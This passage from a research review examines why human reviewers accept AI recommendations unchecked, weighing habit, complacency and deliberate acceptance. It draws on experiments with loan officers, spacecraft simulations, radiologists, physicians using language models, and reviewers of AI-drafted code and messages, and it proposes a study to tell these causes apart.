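Participants who felt less accountable scored higher on complacency, and those with higher scores were more likely to approve the two wrong posts but no more likely to approve the two right ones. The link between accountability and complacency appeared in all six experiments, including one with 160 retail employees.

Le and Kunz randomly assigned participants to high or low accountability, but their main analyses appear to use how accountable each person felt. This weakens the evidence about causes, because conscientious people may feel more accountable and also check more carefully, whatever instructions they read.

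Le and Kunz call weak accountability the primary driver of complacency, but trust in the AI's expertise may matter more. They distinguish complacency from overreliance, which they describe as deferring to AI because one believes it has superior expertise. In their experiment about scheduling appointments at a clinic, accountability alone explained 4% of the variation in complacency scores, and adding overreliance raised this to 15%. People who trusted the AI's expertise also tended to be complacent.

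Parasuraman and Manzey's definition of complacency would classify some reviewers differently from Le and Kunz's. Suppose a loan officer means to open the bank statements but takes a phone call and forgets, and an error gets through. The officer is complacent by Parasuraman and Manzey's definition but not by Le and Kunz's, because the neglect was not intentional. Le and Kunz also allow that the decision to neglect checking may be only "semi-conscious", which brings their view closer to the attention account.

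Le and Kunz's experiments can't show whether the neglect was intentional. Le and Kunz take approving a wrong post without thorough verification as a sign of deliberate omission. But a participant who approved the post about 24-hour opening may have decided not to look up the opening hours, or may have looked them up and missed the difference.

One of their results seems to support the attention account. In an experiment about refund requests, weak accountability was clearly linked to complacency only when the procedure was complicated and participants read that they had other urgent tasks. However, they didn't have to do those tasks, so nothing competed for their attention. In the 1993 experiment, participants actually had to track the target and manage the fuel.

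Holding reviewers accountable for their checks should help if they neglect checking on purpose because nobody will ask about it. In the loan calculation, accountability would raise the reviewer's share of the loss. It would help less if a reviewer already feels fully responsible but their attention has drifted without their noticing.

### Is complacency only a label?

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, and colleagues have argued that complacency is a folk label, an everyday word that seems to explain an accident but only renames it. For example, an investigator might conclude that a crew missed a warning because they were complacent, when the only evidence of their complacency is that they missed the warning. This explanation is circular, and it fits almost any accident in which someone overlooked something.

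Accident statistics give this charge some support. Aerossurance reports that "complacency and over familiarity" was a factor in 75% of accidents and incidents involving British track workers since 2005, and raises the possibility that investigators used it as a convenient label. It also describes safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones's proposal to ask instead whether people saw the risk and, if so, whether they were willing to accept it. For a loan officer, this would mean asking whether they knew the score could be wrong and, if so, why they thought it safe to rely on.

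The reply to Dekker and colleagues' charge of circularity is that researchers can measure complacency before anything goes wrong, by counting how often someone looks at a gauge or opens a record and comparing the count with a standard. The attention account also makes predictions that could be false. For instance, people should detect more failures when they have no other tasks, and in the 1993 experiment they did. The sampling model is perhaps a better answer, because the researchers who proposed it looked for complacency in people who had monitored poorly and concluded that complacency was not the cause.

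This reply holds only if there is both a standard for checking and a record of the person's checks. If a hospital has neither and calls a radiologist complacent after a missed haemorrhage, the miss is its only evidence, and the objection by Dekker and colleagues applies.

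## How to tell habit from complacency

A hospital with a standard and a record of checks could tell that a radiologist had stopped checking, but not why. The radiologist might have a habit of signing, might be paying attention to something else, or might have decided that the tool is good enough to trust. On an ordinary day, the record would look the same in each case. The differences should appear when something changes, such as the screen or the tool's accuracy.

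### What should happen when one thing changes

A reviewer who accepts a recommendation deliberately has decided not to check it. A quota may leave no time to check, or the AI's record may justify trusting it. The table includes deliberate acceptance because it is an alternative explanation to both habit and complacency.

| What changes | If the cause is habit | If the cause is complacency | If acceptance is deliberate |
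|---|---|---|---|
| More repetitions, same reliability | Unchecked acceptance rises, fast at first and then slowly | It rises while trust is still growing | No change once the reviewer knows the reliability |
| Heavier workload | Little change in an established habit, but more slips by people who mean to check | Less checking until the load lifts | Less checking if time is short |
| News that the AI has become less accurate | Unchecked acceptance continues for a time | More checking, if the reviewer believes the news and has attention to spare | More checking, unless a quota still prevents it |
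| A redesigned screen | More checking for a time | Little change | Little change, unless checking becomes quicker or slower |
| Higher stakes | Little change, unless the reviewer notices in time | More checking, if the reviewer has attention to spare | More checking, if the reviewer bears some of the loss |
| A stated intention to check | Predicts checking poorly | Predicts checking poorly when other tasks compete | Predicts checking well |

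Counting repetitions is a poor way to tell habit from complacency, because learned carelessness also makes people check less as correct cases accumulate. The test works better if reviewers know the AI's accuracy from the start. A loan officer who already knows that the model is right 98% of the time learns little from the 500th correct score. If the officer still checks less and less, habit is a better explanation than growing trust.

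Workload best distinguishes habit from complacency when it falls. When the phone stops ringing and the queue empties, a complacent loan officer should go back to checking bank statements, and so should one who had skipped them only because of the queue. An officer with a habit of clicking "approve" would probably keep doing so without checking, at least for a while.

Redesigning the screen comes closest to testing habit alone. If the bank moves the score to another corner and replaces the green box with a word, officers have no new reason to trust the model less. An officer who starts opening bank statements again was probably responding to the old screen. However, anything new attracts attention, and novelty can also bring back reactions that people have lost through habituation. The bank should therefore make the same change for officers who have just started using the model, since they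 would also notice the novelty but have not yet formed a habit.

Higher stakes can change how a reviewer handles a recommendation only if the reviewer can see them before clicking. A loan officer who accepts recommendations deliberately might check a $500,000 application but not a $5,000 one. An officer with a strong habit might accept both without checking and notice the amount only after clicking.

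Asking reviewers what they intend to do identifies those who accept recommendations deliberately. For example, a manager could ask officers before a shift how many of the next 20 files they plan to open. Officers who have decided not to check should give a low number, if they are honest. Those who skip files out of habit or inattention may sincerely say 20 and then open five.

No single row of the table is enough to tell habit from complacency. The best evidence for habit would be a reviewer who intends to check, believes that the AI has got worse, accepts its output unchecked anyway, and starts checking again when the screen changes.

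### Taking away the reason for a response

Learning researchers use the outcome-devaluation test to find out whether a response continues after its outcome has lost its value. They used it to show that well-practised rats keep pressing a bar for food they no longer want. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that the researchers deliver no food during the test, so the rats cannot learn anything new from the result of pressing.

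A bank could run a similar test. Loan officers would work with an accurate model for months, and then the bank would tell them that the model had begun to misread payslips. For the next few days, the officers would get no feedback on their decisions. An officer who understood the warning but kept approving loans the model scored green, without opening a payslip, would resemble the well-practised rats. The bank would have to observe the officers soon after the announcement, since a habit can fade once people start working against it.

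The test has rarely worked as expected in people. De Wit and colleagues report five failed attempts to create habits through extra practice. In one, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some practised each response twice and others 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the electrode on one wrist, which made one of the pedals pointless. The students with more practice were no more likely to keep pressing it.

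Lowering an AI's accuracy changes how often accepting its recommendations leads to a correct decision, but not how much reviewers want to be correct. The closest laboratory equivalent is contingency degradation, in which researchers alter the link between a response and its reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, trained students over three days to press keys for coins when certain shapes appeared. During training, pressing earned coins 60% of the time and not pressing earned nothing. In the test, not pressing earned coins 90% of the time, so students did better by stopping.

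In the first experiment, 50 students trained on one shape for 24 two-minute blocks and on another for six. Their pressing rate fell from about 0.90 to 0.38 presses a second for the first shape and from 0.88 to 0.36 for the second. The extra practice made almost no difference, and two more experiments also found no effect.

People can also appear to act from habit because an experiment failed to devalue the outcome. In earlier studies, people who had eaten their fill of a snack often kept pressing a key to earn more of it, and some researchers took this for habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of them still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They replaced food with money, so that the devalued response cost participants money, and tested 107 students after one or three days of training. Far fewer people kept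 responding, and those who did were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. The length of training again made no difference.

A loan officer who skips the email about the payslips, or assumes it concerns another branch, will go on accepting scores for the same reason as before. Before calling this a habit, a researcher must ask each officer how accurate they think the model is now. A branch average would not be enough, because the few officers who missed the news could be the ones who still don't check.

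The time people have to prepare a response can also affect whether a habit shows. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Hardwick and colleagues that found stronger habits after more practice, but only when people had very little time to prepare. With more time, they could stop the old response and choose the new one. Rafei and colleagues gave people 1,440 training trials over six days, then tested them with between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare. The results differed between people who had to withhold an old response and people who had to replace it with another, so the choice of test affects whether a habit seems to be present.

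Given these failures, habit should not be the first explanation when people in a short experiment keep following an AI that has got worse. The failures don't show that people lack habits, since three days in a laboratory is not much practice and most participants could take their time.

### When the AI's advice gets worse

People keep following AI advice after it becomes unreliable. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed an experiment in which 100 people chose chess moves with AI advice over 30 trials. For one group, the AI was right 80% of the time in the first 20 trials and 20% of the time in the last ten. This group chose a good move in 69.6% of trials just before the change, in 20.8% of the first five trials after it, and in 32.8% of the last five. The moves people chose before seeing the advice did not get worse in this way, so the bad advice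 caused the drop.

If participants had followed every recommendation after the change, they would have chosen a good move about 20% of the time, and their actual rate was close to that at first. They then began to adapt, but of the 48 people whose earlier scores were high enough to analyse, only four (8.3%) got back to at least 90% of their former level by the end.

This looks like a response that continued after the reason for it was gone. But people who have to discover a decline from experience need to see some bad cases before they can notice it, and Liu's analysis doesn't separate participants who had noticed from those who hadn't. Every participant in this group also had the same 20 trials of good advice, so we can't tell whether more good trials would have made them slower to adapt.

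Feedback seems to matter a great deal. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) asked people reasoning questions and then had them discuss five of the questions with an AI. One version of the AI always argued for the right answer and another always argued for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the helpful AI 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the helpful AI persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%.

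Habit can't explain why the group without feedback kept believing the unhelpful AI, because they had only five conversations with it. They had no way of knowing it was wrong. Reliance was high from the beginning and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes, so it didn't need a long run of successes to develop. Loan officers who refuse applicants on a model's advice are in much the same position as this group, and could go on trusting a bad model for years without any habit.

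### Five correct diagnoses or twenty

Researchers have to vary both repetition and whether people see a system fail to separate the two effects. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, did so with 88 engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system on a spacecraft. When a part such as a valve or sensor broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault and, if the student confirmed the diagnosis, carried out the repair.

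The students could check each diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and graphs. Each reading was hidden until a student clicked on it, then stayed visible for ten seconds, so the computer could record which ones each student opened. Meanwhile, the students had to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

All the participants had first spent about four hours learning the system, including how to find faults without the aid, and had passed a test. The researchers told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always cross-check its diagnoses.

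The researchers then assigned the students at random to four groups of 22. Two groups received five correct diagnoses in half an hour before the aid gave a wrong one. The other two received 20 correct diagnoses over two hours. Within each pair, one group had also seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the very start. The table gives the number of students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, which was a commission error:

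| Earlier failure of the aid | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 6 of 22 (27.3%) | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| Yes | 0 of 22 (0%) | 2 of 22 (9.1%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |
| Total | 6 of 44 (13.6%) | 5 of 44 (11.4%) | 11 of 88 (12.5%) |

Seeing 20 correct diagnoses instead of five made no detectable difference to the error rate, which was slightly lower after 20. Students who had seen a single earlier failure were less than a quarter as likely to accept the wrong diagnosis as students who had seen none.

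The earlier failure also affected checking. Among the students who worked for two hours, those who had seen the aid fail opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, and the others opened 92.0%. Neither group opened fewer readings as the session went on.

The students' trust in the aid changed more than their checking did. Those who had not seen it fail came to trust it more over the first three half-hour blocks, but they did not check it less. Those who had seen it fail trusted it much less at first and regained most of their trust as it made correct diagnoses, but they kept opening nearly every reading.

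These results do not fit well with learned carelessness, which Reichenbach and colleagues had expected to find. Growing trust should have led to less checking and then to more errors, but it led to neither. The effect of the early failure does fit the other half of their theory, that failure makes people more careful. It also fits deliberate acceptance, because a student who has just seen a wrong diagnosis has good reason to think another is likely.

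An earlier experiment with a similar simulation also found a quick response to failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested 23 students, some of whom had seen the aid miss faults during training, while the rest had only heard that it could fail. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 80% of the students who had only heard about failures overlooked the fault too, compared with 18.2% of the others. At the next missed fault, the 80% fell to 22.2%. One failure had almost closed the gap, and a strong habit should change much more slowly than that.

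Students who had seen the aid miss faults monitored the system more closely when no alarm was on, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the other students did. At the end, 74% of all the students accepted a wrong diagnosis. A radiologist whose tool has missed a haemorrhage might likewise check unflagged scans more closely but keep accepting the tool's flags.

### Why twenty cases may be too few

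Reichenbach and colleagues' results do not rule out an effect of repetition. With 44 students in each comparison, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16 percentage points fewer errors with 20 diagnoses than with five to 12 points more. Repetition could therefore have nearly doubled the error rate without the experiment detecting it.

Two hours is also much shorter than the weeks or months that Lally and colleagues' volunteers needed. Under the formula from the Singapore alert study, 20 repetitions could produce a weak or a strong habit, depending on the learning rate. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report the same experiment again alongside another, and acknowledge that such effects usually develop over months and years at work.

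A more basic problem is that a habit of unchecked acceptance forms when people repeatedly accept things without checking, and these students hardly ever did. They had practiced opening the readings for hours, and they opened more than nine-tenths of the ones they needed. If the 20 cases strengthened any habit, it was probably checking.

This could explain why students who had seen the aid fail kept checking after much of their trust had returned, when they had less reason to check. However, they were already opening nearly everything, and they never came to trust the aid as much as the other group did. The researchers had also told them to check every time, so obedience would explain their behaviour just as well.

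### Looking without seeing

According to the computer records, six of the 11 students who erred accepted the wrong diagnosis without opening all the readings they needed. The other five had opened everything and could have seen that the diagnosis was wrong.

The researchers had stopped the simulation as soon as each student decided, and asked what the readings had shown. Three of these five students reported that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. A fourth could not recall how two readings compared, although the log showed that he had looked at both. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis but had accepted it anyway, and could not clearly explain why. All but four of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis could recall everything they had checked.

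Manzey and colleagues had already found signs of this in their other experiment, in which 11 of the 18 students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened all the necessary readings. Students who caught the error spent much longer than usual on readings that conflicted with the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual. The researchers concluded that these students still went through the steps of a check but no longer paid attention to what they saw.

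If complacency is a matter of attention, as Parasuraman and Manzey argue, it explains this well. Habit may explain it too, because someone well practised at opening the four readings in the same order can do so while thinking about the carbon dioxide level. Deliberate acceptance is a poor explanation, because a student who had decided to trust the aid could have skipped the readings.

The same experiment shows why less checking isn't always worse. Over time, students stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, while still opening more than 90% of the essential ones. A count of clicks would have shown a decline in checking, although the students had mostly become more efficient. But for the most complicated faults, a proper check also meant trying an action and watching its effect, and students with the most automated aid often skipped that step.

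In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. The defective code still passed the basic tests that came with the task. Participants often ran general checks that could not have revealed the defect, and some found evidence of the defect but misread it. When participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five 79% of the time.

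Opening a record is therefore only minimal evidence that a reviewer checked the AI's recommendation. The time the reviewer spends on the record is better evidence, especially if it increases when the record contradicts the AI. Occasionally asking reviewers what the record showed would provide stronger evidence still.

### When a decision turns into a habit

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) divides automation bias into two forms. In weak automation bias, people follow an automated recommendation without checking easily available evidence that contradicts it. In strong automation bias, they know about this evidence but follow the recommendation anyway because they give it too much authority. Jovchevski and colleagues think the weak form resembles complacency and may amount to negligence, and that the strong form is a kind of deference.

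By this distinction, the six students who skipped readings showed weak automation bias, and the one who knew what the readings meant showed the strong form. The four who looked at the readings without taking them in fit neither description well. They had consulted the evidence, so they were not neglecting it in the usual way, but they could hardly defer to the aid over evidence they had not registered.

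We also can't tell from the division between weak and strong automation bias whether habit is involved. A loan officer who clicks "approve" out of habit and one who is distracted by a phone both show weak automation bias. Strong automation bias is less likely to be a habit, because the officer has noticed a conflict and settled it in the model's favour. Jovchevski and colleagues add that errors caused by an unreasonable workload may not count as automation bias. If a bank allows two minutes for a file that takes ten to check, the officer's unchecked acceptance reflects the bank's time limit more than the officer's judgment.

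One reviewer may also skip checks for different reasons at different times. Suppose a loan officer decides in the second week to skip the bank statements for green scores because the model has been right so far. This is a deliberate judgment, and the officer would start checking again on learning of a fault in the model. By the sixth month, skipping the statements may have become a habit. An officer who learns of the fault then may believe the news, mean to open the statements, and still find that several applications have gone through without them. An interview in the sixth month might only bring out the original reason for skipping them.

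Regular users of AI describe both states. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one user said of an AI system, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another knew that skipping the evaluation was a bad idea and called it a problem of discipline, not awareness. A third said that when very busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." These are memories of past lapses from a group of 12, so they don't show how often one state turns into the other.

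Checking can change in the same way. A lawyer may at first open each cited case to read it, and later open each one because that is the usual step before signing. The log would be the same either way, but the habit of checking protects clients only if the lawyer still reads the cases.

### Following AI users over time

If habits take months to form, the most useful studies would follow the same reviewers for months. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months, with a questionnaire based partly on UTAUT. The share who used AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. Over the same period, people became less confident that they could prove an AI's answer to a difficult problem correct. On the hardest of four mathematics problems, 47.8% answered correctly, but confidence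 in the answers was about 35 percentage points higher.

We would expect this pattern if heavier use led to less checking, but the survey is weak evidence that it does. The three rounds had 21, 36 and 23 participants, and some people left or joined between rounds, so part of the change may be due to who answered. There was no comparison group. The researchers measured whether people felt able to verify an answer, and someone who feels unable to may still try.

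Reviewers' ability could also decline. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes a four-week study in which people judged items before, during and after getting help from an AI. Their accuracy without the AI fell over the four weeks, and it fell more steeply straight after they had used the AI than before. The researchers suggest short-term dependency or tiredness as causes. The study measured skill and not checking, but a radiologist who has become worse at reading scans gets less from opening one, and so has less reason to do it. Lost skill could therefore also explain unchecked acceptance, and a survey could easily mistake it for habit.

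Confidence can grow within a single session. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip. In one of their two studies, they randomly chose who saw AI advice. The advice raised people's confidence in the AI and in themselves. The researchers had secretly removed an important step from each AI plan, and people who relied on the advice tended to miss that step. So trust can rise even though the AI has not been shown to be right, and a reviewer could become less careful after a handful of cases.

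Greater care may not last long either. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants sometimes met a task in which the AI's code visibly failed. When the next task contained a hidden defect, they found and fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one task with correct code came in between, they did so in only 1 of 11 cases (9.1%). The second figure comes from six people, and different tasks appeared in different positions, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

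This seems to conflict with Reichenbach and colleagues' finding that one failure kept students careful for two hours. The students in the spacecraft experiment had learned which readings to open for each fault, so being careful meant following a known procedure. The programmers had to work out for themselves what might be wrong. A procedure may be easier to keep up than suspicion, though the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

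None of these studies logged which evidence the same people opened over several months, so we can't tell whether checking declines and then levels off as a habit forms, drops as soon as people begin to trust the AI, or changes with workload.

### An experiment that could separate them

A decisive study would vary repetition, reliability and the screen independently. Suppose a group of banks recruits several hundred loan officers who have never used a credit model. The researchers tell each officer truthfully how accurate the model is, so that later cases teach them little about it. They then assign the officers at random on three points:

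| What varies | One half | Other half |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations seen before the test | 100 | 2,000 |
| Accuracy of the model before the test | 90% | 99% |
| Screen during the test | Unchanged | Redesigned, with the same number of clicks |

This makes eight groups. Officers who see only 100 recommendations would handle their remaining applications without the model, so that everyone gets equal practice at lending. At 40 applications a day, 2,000 applications would take ten weeks. The software would log which documents officers opened and for how long, and would occasionally prompt them to say what a document had shown.

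Just before the test, the officers would rate how automatically they accept recommendations without opening the record, and say how many of the next 20 they intend to check. The researchers would then announce that the model's accuracy had fallen to 80%, and ask each officer to repeat the new figure and say whether they believed it. The officers would get no feedback during the test. Each would review half of their test cases in a quiet period and half alongside other urgent work.

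The analysis would estimate the probability *P* that an officer accepts a given recommendation unchecked:

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁I + *b*₂A + *b*₃N + *b*₄R + *b*₅S + *b*₆(N × S) + *b*₇E

I is the officer's intention to check and A is the automaticity rating. N is 1 for officers who saw 2,000 recommendations, R is 1 for those who had the more accurate model, and S is 1 for those with the redesigned screen. E is how often the officer accepted recommendations without checking them in the first 100 cases. Including E prevents us from mistaking officers who were careless from the start for officers who formed a habit.

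If habit is at work, *b*₂ should be positive, meaning that officers who accept more automatically check less than others with the same intentions. The more important number, *b*₆, should be negative, because a new screen should reduce unchecked acceptance most among officers with long practice on the old one. The researchers assign both practice and screens at random, so this result would not depend on how well officers report their own automatic behaviour.

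Complacency should produce a large difference between the busy and quiet periods, and perhaps a positive *b*₄ if officers still trust a model that used to be 99% accurate. The redesign should then affect experienced officers no more than new ones. If acceptance is deliberate, intention to check should explain most of the differences between officers, and the announcement should change both the intention and the behaviour.

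Officers who see more recommendations also meet more errors, and a single error can make people more careful, so the researchers should record how many errors each officer caught. The study would also have to be large. If each officer faced only one wrong recommendation, as the spacecraft students did at the end, the researchers would need about 290 officers in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the officers' error rate from 20% to 30%. Giving each officer several wrong recommendations and logging every document would reduce that number.

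The researchers could easily add the three UTAUT2 habit statements, reworded for the credit model. If the answers predicted unchecked acceptance after accounting for intention, UTAUT2 would explain more about review than it was designed to. If only the automaticity rating did, habit would still be part of the explanation, but the UTAUT2 scale would be the wrong way to measure it.

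## Clinicians reviewing AI findings, advice and drafts

Researchers have mostly studied how clinicians review AI output by mixing incorrect output with correct output and counting how often clinicians catch the errors. Most of these experiments last a single session, which is too short for a habit to form. A few health systems have also logged what the same clinicians did with AI output over months. These logs are more informative about habit, although they usually record whether clinicians edited the output, not whether they checked it.

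### What a check costs

Clinicians often read images that AI has marked, take diagnostic or treatment advice from a language model, and approve notes or messages that AI has drafted. Checking is much easier in some of these tasks than in others:

| Task | Cue | Quickest response | What a check takes | When an error comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a marked image | A mark, or a screen without marks | Agree and open the next image | A look at the marked spot, or a search of the whole image if there is no mark | Often at the next scan or when symptoms appear |
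| Taking a model's advice | A confident written answer | Adopt the suggested diagnosis | Working through the case again | When a test contradicts it or treatment fails |
| Approving a note | A finished draft | Sign | Comparing the draft with what happened in the visit | When another clinician relies on the note, if ever |
| Approving a message | A finished reply | Send | Opening the patient's record | When the patient writes back or comes to harm |

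In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that a doctor can check a marked spot with little effort by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more as its output gets harder to verify. We would expect this if people weigh the effort of checking, even if they have no habit of accepting AI output.

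Even frequent AI errors can go unnoticed. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez describes an evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could hardly have worked out these rates themselves.

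### Wrong marks and missing marks

In the best-known experiment on images, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

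| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists never rated the mammograms without suggestions, so we can't tell how much of each gap came from wrong suggestions doing harm and how much from right ones helping. Sánchez adds that the error rate was far higher than in clinical use and that no patient depended on the ratings.

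Trust explains these results better than habit does. The radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, which gave them good reason to trust the system but very little practice at accepting its advice. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), readers got faster during the experiment. They may have been growing careless or just getting used to the software. In the release, Dratsch warned that automation bias may become a concern because screening is so repetitive, but the experiment did not test the effect of repetition.

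Experience in the table means experience reading mammograms, not using AI. All 27 radiologists were new to this system, so none had an existing habit of accepting its suggestions. The senior radiologists probably did better because they could judge a mammogram more easily themselves, which made the system's suggestions easier to check.

Later studies found a similar pattern. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans, once with AI marks and once without. Where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and 7 of 30 with them. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. This study gives better evidence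 that wrong marks change readers' judgments than the 2023 experiment did, because the same people read the same scans both ways.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025) also concludes that young pathologists are the most vulnerable.

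Readers may rely on AI even more when it marks nothing. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an eye-tracking study from July 2026. Ten mammography readers examined 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. In the 14 cases where the tool had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

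The readers' eye movements changed much less than their results. On the missed cancers, they made 0.44 fixations a second with AI and 0.47 without it, and each fixation was about 4% shorter with AI. If these averages cover whole images, readers could have looked nearly as much as they did without AI, but not at the cancer. They could also have looked at the cancer without recognising it, like the students in the spacecraft experiment who opened a reading but did not take it in.

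The readers did not simply accept what the AI marked. In 14 other cases, the tool had marked something harmless, and readers correctly cleared 39% of them with AI, up from 21% without it. A habit of agreeing with marks would have lowered that share. The tool also gave each mark a suspicion score out of 100, and low scores may have reassured the readers. In one normal case, six of the ten readers suspected cancer without AI, but only two did when the tool scored its marks 10 and 35.

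Complacency is the best explanation for the missed cancers, since readers seem to have left part of the search to the AI. But the researchers did not vary the readers' workload, so we can't tell whether readers' attention drifted or they decided that unmarked areas were probably safe. The AI also missed 14 of the 40 cancers, far more than readers would normally expect. Examining the marks took time. Cases with four or more marks took a median of 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for cases with none.

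### Faulty advice from a language model

Unlike software that only marks images, a language model offers a diagnosis and reasons for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. In mid-2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical resources. Half the physicians, chosen at random, received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

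Physicians who received AI advice with errors in three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Both scores are averages over all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap in those cases would be about 28 points.

Both groups in the trial had AI advice, although *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a talk announcement from the Saudi university KAUST, describes the comparison group as unassisted. The trial therefore can't show whether faulty advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that did include a baseline, and wrong advice pushed their accuracy below it.

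All the physicians in the Pakistani trial had taken the training, so the trial doesn't show that training is useless. KAUST's announcement also describes a randomised trial in which AI-literacy training raised diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points. Training may help doctors make better use of a model's good advice even if it doesn't fully protect them from bad advice.

Habit is an unlikely cause of these errors, because six different cases involve hardly any repetition. Extreme time pressure is also an unlikely cause, since the physicians had about 12 minutes per case and didn't have to use the advice. They may have trusted the model, or lacked the knowledge to see what was wrong with a plausible answer. The scores alone don't show whether a misled physician had looked anything up.

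Sánchez describes another experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Doctors therefore don't need practice with AI to accept bad advice from it. They may treat a model's answer much as they treat a respected colleague's.

They also respond to information about how reliable the advice is. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again three of the recommendations contained errors. Half the physicians also learned how accurate the model was on a standard test and saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light beside each recommendation. The researchers calculated the ratings with three other language models. Physicians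 who saw the ratings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

We would expect this if physicians had accepted the advice because they trusted it, since they relied on it differently once they knew more about it. They may have checked the low-rated recommendations more carefully, or they may have rejected any that had a red light, which would mean following one automated recommendation instead of another.

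Clinicians may not know when AI has misled them. *Automation complacency* (Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 study in which nearly half of the errors clinicians made with AI assistance were linked to the AI misleading them. The clinicians interviewed denied having been misled. A hospital that asks its doctors whether they accept AI advice too readily could therefore get a reassuring but wrong answer.

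*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a trial in real clinics that found no sign that doctors copied AI advice. A computer did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. However, the notes could have looked alike because doctors ignored the chatbot, or because its assessment usually matched what they would have written anyway.

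### Drafts that only need a click

The quickest way to handle a draft is to sign or send it. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and planted errors in four of the drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of this 2025 study, reports that doctors missed two-thirds of the wrong drafts on average. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each wrong draft, and only one doctor corrected all four.

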